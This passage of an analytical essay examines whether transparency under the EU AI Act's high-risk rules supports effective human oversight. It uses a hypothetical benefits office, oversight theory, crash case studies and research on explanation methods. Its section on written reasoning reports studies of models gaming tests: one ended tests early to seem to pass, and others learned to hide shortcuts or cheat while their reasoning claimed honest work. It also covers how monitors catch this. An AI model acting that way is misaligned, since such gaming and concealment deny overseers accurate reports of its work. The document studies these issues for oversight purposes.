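Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to establish how much of the Act's high-risk regime addresses AI risks directly. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate obligations, using the numbering of the text and verbs such as "shall" to separate them. They removed 24 that either imposed no obligation of their own, only gave permission, or concerned bodies such as the Commission. This left 87, all in Articles 9 to 15.

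Four raters independently sorted these requirements into three categories. An AI-risk requirement directly addresses a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased training data. A process requirement makes the provider set up or run a procedure. A documentation requirement makes the provider produce, maintain or disclose a particular document or piece of information. The raters first practised on 21 requirements and refined their instructions until they agreed well enough. They then classified all 87, and a vote weighted by each rater's confidence decided each requirement's category.

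| Article | AI risk | Process | Documentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10, data | 11 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 11, technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12, logs | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 13, transparency | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 14, human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 27 | 40 | 20 | 87 |

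Only 31 per cent of the requirements directly address AI-specific risks. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act relies primarily on governance and documentation rather than direct technical controls. In Article 13, on transparency, 14 of the 16 requirements concern documentation, while in Article 14, on oversight, 8 of the 12 concern AI risk. The two exceptions in Article 13 are duties to disclose foreseeable circumstances that may create risks and to communicate limitations that could lead to misuse or over-reliance.

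These figures support the compliance reading of Article 13, but less strongly than they appear to. The raters classified what each provision requires providers to do and did not examine the effects of doing it. Article 9 scores zero for AI risk even though its purpose is to make providers find and reduce risks. Schnitzer and colleagues say that this reflects the kind of obligation and does not mean that the content is irrelevant to risk. A statement of tested accuracy also counts as documentation, but it could lead an office to buy a safer system.

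The method also hides overlaps between categories because each requirement counts only once in the final totals, even though raters could give it a secondary category. At least one rater saw an AI risk in 44 of the 87 requirements, but the final total was 27. The study's separate list of 40 AI risk sources includes a lack of transparency during operation and outputs that people cannot interpret.

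The raters agreed reasonably well. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69 for the three categories combined. It was lowest, at 0.61, for whether a requirement addressed AI risk, the judgement on which the main finding depends. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that people with legal training might classify the provisions differently.

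### Risk control in the draft standards

The draft standards for the Act borrow from product safety. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) has a clause titled "Hierarchy of risk control", followed by clauses on verifying control measures and evaluating residual risk. Its introduction describes a process that includes monitoring whether controls are effective. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The vendor of the benefits system would therefore have to decide whether 500 wrong recommendations a month is acceptable, and justify that decision.

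Part 3 of prEN 18229 covers human oversight. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German publication of the draft, includes "Limitations on residual risk" under the oversight measures that deployers carry out. It also lists "Testing for automation bias". Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

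## The argument that transparency enables oversight

The usual argument for treating transparency as a safety control is that it makes human oversight possible. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, argues in a non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act that people cannot monitor a system unless they understand how it works, and cannot understand it unless it is transparent. One of the guide's two running examples is a system that grants aid to families, much like the one in the benefits office.

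Even if AESIA is right that oversight requires transparency, it does not follow that transparency reduces harm. That conclusion needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. An overseer needs information about a system in order to correct it.
2. The overseer has the power, time and motive to act on the information.
3. The information is true of the system.
4. The information helps the overseer tell wrong outputs from right ones.
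5. The overseer's interventions remove more harm than they add.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. A caseworker might receive an accurate warning about a wrong refusal, understand it, and still send the refusal because her manager discourages overrides. Or she might feel free to override but do it with poor judgment, reversing more correct recommendations than wrong ones, as she would if she overrode at random.

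Premises 3 to 5 depend on how accurate explanations are and how well people detect errors, both of which researchers have tested in experiments. Premises 1 and 2 depend more on what the overseer's job involves.

### What an overseer needs to know

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made an accident worse because they had the wrong information. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

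The operators had the power to intervene but lacked a reliable reading of the water level. They did not particularly need an account of how the automatic safety system worked. Overseers of AI may also be able to do a good deal if they know how well a system performs (how often it errs, and in which cases), even if they know little about its inner workings (which facts it uses, and how it combines them).

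Suppose the benefits office learns that 200 of the system's 500 monthly errors concern self-employed applicants, who make up 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants. The error rate is 20 per cent for them and about 3 per cent for everyone else. Caseworkers could find up to 40 per cent of the errors by checking every self-employed applicant's file by hand, which is 10 per cent of all files. They would not need to know why the system handles self-employment badly.

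The philosopher Alex John London draws on medicine to defend relying on tested performance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors could use both drugs because experience and trials had shown what the drugs did. Theories about mechanisms have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials disproved it.

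London concludes that hospitals should judge an AI system by testing it on the task it will perform, and should use it only for tasks on which it has passed. *"Just" accuracy?*, an article critical of this view, summarises it as the claim that accuracy supported by evidence matters most in decisions based on AI. A hospital that chose a simpler model over a more accurate opaque one would miss some diagnoses it could have made.

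One rebuttal is that drug trials transfer to new settings better than tests of AI models do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes critics who point out that a model can perform much worse even at another hospital in the same city, because the data differ. The benefits system could become less accurate if a factory closure brought in applicants unlike those in the test data. But the office could discover this by measuring errors again, so the rebuttal is a better argument for continual testing than for knowing the mechanism.

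*"Just" accuracy?* raises a different objection, that fairness requires explanations when AI helps allocate medical resources. The same could be said of income support. This is a reason to give applicants an explanation, but it does not show that an explanation would help a caseworker find errors.

London's argument works better for the decision to adopt a system than for the oversight of single cases. A doctor who prescribes lithium can see whether the patient improves and change the treatment if not. A caseworker who wrongly refuses an application may never learn of the mistake unless the applicant complains. She can use the system's test results to decide which groups of files to check, but not to identify which recommendation in a group is wrong.

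### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people need to understand the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls for models that are interpretable by design. She rejects post-hoc explanations of opaque models as a substitute, partly because they can misdescribe what the model does.

One of Rudin's reasons is that an overseer often knows something the system does not, and must decide how much to adjust the recommendation for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is, so judges have to add that factor themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Similarly, a caseworker whose applicant mentions losing a job last week may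 ignore the job loss or count it twice unless she can see whether the system has already counted it.

Understanding a model can also expose a flaw that tests miss. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the type of X-ray machine. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital and then fail when the hospital bought new machines. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have made the problem obvious. Tests at several hospitals might also have revealed it, but only if the hospitals differed in how they used their machines.

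Rudin says that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to a common view that Schnurr shares. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Fewer inputs also give staff fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

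Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. London objects to sacrificing accuracy for interpretability, and Rudin denies that developers usually have to. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to choose the opaque one. They disagree mostly about how often such a model exists, which is an empirical question.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age and number of convictions. A benefits office holds similar data, including income, household size and employment status. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images, but she expects that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Her article also predates the large language models that an office might now use to read applicants' letters.

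Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, would make the deployer prove that no interpretable model came close in accuracy. The AI Act contains no such rule. Rudin's weaker alternative is a transparency duty. An organisation that introduces an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The benefits office could then see, before buying, how much accuracy it would gain from a system that its caseworkers cannot understand.

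The first premise is therefore true, but the information an overseer needs varies with the decision. Knowing how a system performed in tests may be enough to decide whether to buy or suspend it. A caseworker deciding whether a new fact should change a recommendation also needs to know whether the system has taken that fact into account.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The second premise is that the overseer can and will act on what she knows. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what this takes. Their team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists starts from the assumption that oversight exists mainly to mitigate risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

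| Condition | Meaning | In the benefits office | Closest provisions of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | Her override changes what the applicant receives | Art. 14(4)(d) and (e); authority under Art. 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | She can find out that the recorded income is wrong | Art. 14(4)(a) and (c), partly (b); competence and training under Art. 26(2) |
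| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is alert enough to check the file properly | Art. 14(4)(d) and (e), partly (b) |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | She cares more about a correct decision than a quick one | Little direct equivalent |

An overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, on the definition Sterz and colleagues adopt. They therefore summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

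Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and match each one to whichever of four conditions for oversight it affects. In their matching, transparency, in the form of understandable systems and interpretable inputs and outputs, contributes only to epistemic access, while training can contribute to all four conditions. They based the matching on reasoning and earlier research and did not run an experiment of their own.

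The letters in the table follow the European Commission's text of Article 14(4), which requires the vendor to enable overseers to (a) understand and monitor the system, (b) remain aware of automation bias, (c) interpret the system's output, (d) disregard or override it, and (e) stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the office itself to choose and support competent overseers.

Together, the two provisions cover most of the first three conditions. But Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. If the system reads an annual income as a monthly one, a caseworker could interpret the output correctly and still miss the error. Neither provision mentions time, although an office could hardly support its caseworkers without giving them enough. Sterz and colleagues also note that the law regulates people's actions more than their intentions,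 and that the threat of penalties gives organisations a reason to comply.

An inspector would also have trouble checking whether overseers meet these conditions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes Article 14 as a capability standard, meaning that someone must be able to override the system, not merely be present. An inspector can see that the office assigned and trained a caseworker, but an office could have complete training records even if no caseworker had time to override anything. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls such procedures a poor proxy for the capability.

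### Time and motive in the benefits office

Suppose the office has 20 caseworkers, each with 140 working hours a month. That makes 2,800 hours for 10,000 applications, or about 17 minutes per application. If a proper check of income and household records takes 30 minutes, the caseworkers can check at most 5,600 applications and must approve the other 4,400 recommendations unread. If they choose which files to check at random, about 220 of the 500 errors would get through even if they caught every error in the files they checked.

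Better information could save some of this time. Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting the outputs that most need review. The office could do this by sending every self-employed applicant's file for a full check, which would use 500 of the 2,800 hours and cover up to 200 errors. The office would still have to give caseworkers half an hour for each of those files, and an instruction manual cannot ensure that it does.

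Even overseers who have enough time may lack the motivation to check a system's output carefully. A caseworker both decides applications and oversees the system that advises her, and Sterz and colleagues warn that such double roles create conflicts. Their example is a hiring manager who must both correct unfair rankings and interview only the best candidates. If the benefits office rewards caseworkers for the number of files they close, the time they spend on careful checks reduces their reward.

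Holding overseers accountable can strengthen or weaken oversight. A caseworker who expects to justify her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she must write a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful recommendation stand.

McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that this kind of conflict is common: the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, but that person is penalised for doing so. The article is an opinion piece with little data, but it cites the case of contractors who grade answers from OpenAI's models. 404 Media reported in September 2026 that several had lost their jobs for getting AI to do the grading. They presumably had the information they needed to judge the answers themselves.

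Employers can influence people's motives through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and work design research, suggests that a stimulating job with real autonomy makes good intentions more likely, although designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions.

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. She had been operating it for about 19 minutes, according to the abstract of the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

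Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the investigators' early findings. The car's sensors registered Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. The software did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking was also off. Elish cites an expectation that that system would have stopped the car in time.

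An alarm at that point would have come too late to help much. A car at 43 miles per hour covers about 25 metres in 1.3 seconds. If Vasquez had taken one second to look up and react, she would have had about 6 metres left to brake. An earlier alarm would have required better software, because the system had detected Herzberg but, according to Fox News, had failed to determine that she was heading into the car's path.

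Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal, which questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

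Elish uses the case to illustrate what she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Days after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

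Vasquez could still brake and steer, however, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber employees used for work. The investigators also blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power but lacked self-control, though Uber had given her a task that makes self-control difficult. People's attention drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and Elish notes that they are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Google changed the focus of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem".

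Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and partly because the technicians could not see the malfunction.

Transparency may do more to shift responsibility than to prevent harm when overseers lack the time or power to use the information they receive. It is easier to blame a caseworker who saw a warning, even if she had 17 minutes for the whole file, than a technician who could not see a fault. Lack of power may also affect how informed people feel. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between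 themselves and a drone crash.

### Agents that act faster than people can follow

Unlike the benefits system, which produces one recommendation and waits for a caseworker, an AI agent takes a series of actions on its own to reach a goal, often using other software. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable and that the system affects the world through human users. They find the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without human users.

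Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, but the same set-up at *The Wall Street Journal* lost over 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console. These losses built up over many actions rather than coming from a single wrong output, and a supervisor who looked at one discount at a time might have found each one harmless.

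Suppose the benefits office replaces its system with an agent that requests documents, contacts employers, updates records and issues payments, taking 30 actions per application. The caseworkers would have 2,800 hours a month to review 300,000 actions, or about 34 seconds per action. If the agent completes all 30 actions in a minute, the payment or refusal goes out before anyone has read the second step, even if the log is complete, accurate and readable.

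The office could restore some control by requiring a caseworker to approve every refusal before it takes effect, while letting the agent request documents without approval. This would give the caseworker time to check the decisions where an error does the most damage, but it would make the agent somewhat slower.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on risk management. The contents list published by DIN shows that this clause has headings for "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently expect that for some systems no overseer could step in fast enough. They also list three categories of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review.

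Retrospective review suits systems that act faster than people can follow, but it cannot prevent harm that happens before the review. If a caseworker reviews the agent's decisions a week later, the office can pay a wrongly refused applicant what it owes but cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

### Green's alternative: review before deployment

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that lawmakers have relied on the second premise without checking it. He examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, 8 were policy guidance, and 10 concerned controversial risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

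Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight. First, on his reading of the research, people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Second, a law may permit an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it, so a bad algorithm can become lawful even when the oversight is ineffective. Agencies then gain a false sense of security, and they and their vendors can blame front-line staff for errors. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on overseers more mixed, and warn against rejecting oversight before working out what would make it effective.

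Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, does not suit the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human overseer. The agency must also produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Second, the agency must publish its justification and wait for democratic review and approval before using the algorithm.

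This proposal still depends on transparency but gives the information to different people. Reviewers would have the time and power that caseworkers lack, since they could spend weeks on the benefits system's test results and could stop the office from using the system. Their motives are less certain, because a government counting on the system to save money might accept weak evidence, and perhaps few members of the public would read that evidence.

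The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the office to send the authority a fundamental rights assessment. But the office does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 does not require evidence that the office's caseworkers catch errors.

A system approved with a 5 per cent error rate would still make 500 wrong recommendations a month, and the office would still need caseworkers to look for them. Under Green's proposal, the office would have to show in advance that its caseworkers could find these errors.

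## Are the explanations true to the system?

The third premise in the argument for transparency is that the information an overseer receives accurately describes the system. The benefits office can check a stated error rate by counting errors, but post-hoc explanations are harder to check. An explanation can sound sensible and still misdescribe what the model did, and a caseworker who believes it may look for the error in the wrong part of the file.

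### How feature attribution works

Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which divide a model's output among the facts, or features, that the model used. A popular method called SHAP does this with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the gains from a game among its players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order of adding them.

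Suppose the benefits system uses only income and postcode to give each application a score from 0 to 100, and recommends refusal above 60. One applicant's score is 50 with no features, 60 with income alone, 55 with postcode alone and 80 with both.

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 60 − 50 = 10 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Postcode, then income | 80 − 55 = 25 | 55 − 50 = 5 |
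| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Income receives 17.5 points and postcode 12.5, which add up to the 30 points between the starting score and the final one. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software often estimates the average.

A caseworker could easily misread these numbers. Income alone adds 10 points and postcode alone adds 5, but together they add 30. The method splits the 15 extra points from the combination equally between the two, so it attributes 17.5 points to income. If the caseworker finds that the recorded income is wrong, she might expect a correction to lower the score by 17.5 points to 62.5, which would still mean refusal. But with the same postcode and other applicants' incomes, the score would average 55, low enough for a grant.

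### How the baseline changes the answer

A model that takes income as an input cannot run without it, so a score "with no features" needs substitute values. The usual version of SHAP takes them from a reference group, such as the people in the training data, and averages the resulting scores to get the baseline. In the example, 50 is the average score for the reference group, and 60 is the average after replacing everyone's income with the applicant's.

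Now suppose the vendor uses only people from the applicant's postcode as the reference group, and their incomes resemble everyone else's. The baseline rises to 55 because everyone in the group has her postcode. Adding her postcode therefore changes nothing, and adding her income raises the score from 55 to 80.

| Reference group | No features | Income alone | Postcode alone | Both | Income receives | Postcode receives |
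|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 60 | 55 | 80 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Applicants from her postcode | 55 | 80 | 55 | 80 | 25 | 0 |

Both attributions are correct. The first explains why she scores higher than applicants in general, and the second why she scores higher than her neighbours. But the second would not show a caseworker that the postcode affects the score, and the caseworker might well want to question that effect.

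*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar shift on an artificial dataset of two population groups. Changing the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other, even though the model and the person stay the same.

### Methods that disagree about the same output

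The explanation also depends on the method. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE ranked the ninth feature highest.

Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

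The paper also partly defends the methods on the grounds that many of them compute different quantities and so should be expected to disagree. Disagreement reveals a fault only when the methods share the same baseline and other settings, or when one method gives different answers on repeated runs. This defence is fair, but it helps the caseworker only if her screen shows which quantity she is looking at, and a list headed "reasons for this recommendation" doesn't show that.

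Even within one method, the settings can change the explanation. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, examines methods that alter parts of an input and measure how the output changes. The choice of replacement values can strongly affect the explanation, much as the choice of reference group does in the benefits example.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to differences in how they treat features that act in combination, like the 15 shared points above, and features that are correlated. It divides the cases into regions where combinations and correlations have little influence, so that the methods give more consistent explanations. Consistency makes explanations easier to use, but consistent explanations could still mislead a caseworker about what would happen if she corrected the income.

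Two models can also reach the same output for different reasons. Bordt's team trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on diabetes data. The two agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds that models with matching predictions can differ in their attributions, and identifies the type of model as the cause. Both explanations may be accurate, since the models may work differently. But if the vendor replaced its model, an applicant whose file had not changed could get the same refusal with a new list of reasons.

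### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Caseworkers and applicants often want to know what would happen if a fact were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular explanation methods cannot reliably answer this question.

The result covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, as 17.5 and 12.5 add up to 30. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

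The problem is clearest in a model that uses only income. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline. If her score is 80 and the baseline is 50, the attribution is 30, whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof extends this to models with many features. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, a sufficiently flexible type of model includes one that has both. This is because the attribution also depends on how the model treats people far from her, so changing the model there can give the attribution any value. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell whether more income helps or hurts her. The test's sensitivity and specificity (the probabilities of correctly detecting a behaviour and correctly ruling it out) add up to at most 1,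 which is no better than a coin toss.

This worst-case result applies to moderately flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, but it does not show that attributions mislead about every such model. The team therefore also ran experiments on ten neural networks trained on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Methods that used only the model's behaviour close to the case sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The networks tested are now old, but this does not affect the theorem.

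Some explanations are informative only when the model is simple enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the output already reveals. It proves that SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that standard attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions if their features are correlated, although attributions to groups of features can. The two results are compatible because an explanation can narrow the possibilities without representing the function accurately.

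Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful post-hoc explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and prove a version of this for tabular data. If they are right, these methods work best on simple models, where people need them least. An office that wants reliable explanations might then do better with a model that caseworkers can read directly.

Bilodeau et al. suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The benefits system could rerun an application with 20 different incomes and show the caseworker where the recommendation changes. The results would be accurate for every income tested, though they would not summarise the whole model.

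### When the explainer wants to win the argument

Vendors have to choose among explanation methods and baselines, and a less honest vendor can exploit that choice. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. Developers who use explanations to debug their own model are in a cooperative setting, while a bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial one, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal.

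An explanation helps the applicant contest the decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. But Bordt's team argues that a complicated model's output generally has no single true reason, only different summaries of how the model behaves. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference group and even the model, so it can present whichever plausible explanation is hardest to contest. An examiner has no correct answer to compare that explanation with.

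The team studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change, such as a higher income, that would have led to a different decision. In a standard German credit dataset, it found more than 100 of these explanations to choose from for each person when it used a common type of opaque model.

Providers can also deceive deliberately. Günther and colleagues note that earlier researchers showed that providers can manipulate several popular explanation methods and that outsiders have difficulty auditing explanations afterwards.

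To catch this by checking the explanations against the system, an inspector would need to run cases through the system herself. Bordt's team points out that she could then ignore the explanations and test the system for discrimination directly, on data she chooses.

The argument is weaker for a caseworker than for an applicant. The office and its caseworkers should both want correct decisions, so their setting is mostly cooperative. The vendor's interests are more mixed because it benefits if its recommendations look reasonable, and it also chooses the explanation method. A regulator could reduce this discretion by prescribing the method and the reference group, but the vendor would still choose the model.

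### Written reasoning in language models

Many large language models offer a different kind of explanation by writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, and the text may omit whatever determined the answer. If the benefits office used such a model to read applicants' letters, a caseworker might still read the chain of thought as they would a colleague's notes.

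Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer. The researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

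Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that ended tests early so that it seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of this cheating, while one also given the reasoning caught 95 per cent.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

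Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

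These figures show that a model's reasoning can look cleaner while its behaviour gets worse. An office that judged a new version of its system by reading the reasoning could mistake a worse version for an improvement. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures do not show how often models on the market hide their shortcuts.

Other training choices can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models. In the training runs that included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

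The office could run its own version of the hint test. It could change only the applicant's name in 200 letters, see how often the recommendation changed, and check whether the reasoning ever mentioned the name. This would reveal influences that the reasoning left out, but only those the office had thought to test.

### Does Article 13 require explanation methods?

Given these problems, it matters whether the AI Act requires vendors to use explanation methods. In the European Commission's text of Article 13(3), the instructions for use must cover two items only "where applicable": the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret that output. The instructions must also cover oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and this requirement is not qualified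 by "where applicable".

On a narrow reading, the vendor must describe any explanation features the system has, and "where applicable" allows for systems that have none. On a broader reading, the vendor of an opaque model may have to add such features. The general duty in Article 13(1) to let deployers interpret a system's output does not include the words "where applicable".

Schnurr takes the narrower view, arguing that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally satisfy the requirement. He would require interpretable models or post-hoc methods only where an analysis of a particular field, such as medicine or credit, shows a need for them. His paper appeared through a project that received support or input from two national regulators, and from Amazon and Microsoft, two companies that stand to gain from a lighter duty.

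Bordt and colleagues also concluded that the 2021 draft arguably contained no duty to explain. They warned that if the final Act required a strong form of explainability, providers could not use opaque models for high-risk purposes, because post-hoc methods could not meet the requirement. Buscemi and colleagues include explainability among the properties of a model that an assessor should verify, but they do not present their list as binding.

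The narrow reading fits the wording better, since Article 13 names no method and refers to explanation only conditionally. But the vendor would still have to tell the office what a score of 80 means and when to distrust it. If the system does generate explanations, the article does not expressly require them to be faithful. However, Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be "correct", and an authority could argue that a false explanation does not enable anyone to interpret an output.

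Schnurr suggests that a measure of uncertainty may sometimes reduce risk more than an explanation does. Suppose the benefits system is 99 per cent confident in 9,000 of its monthly recommendations and 59 per cent confident in the other 1,000. If these figures are accurate, the first group contains about 90 errors and the second about 410. Caseworkers who checked only the second group could find up to 82 per cent of the errors without knowing the reasons for any recommendation. The office could also test the confidence figures by counting the errors in each group, but it has no correct attribution to compare with a SHAP explanation.

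### Explanation cards

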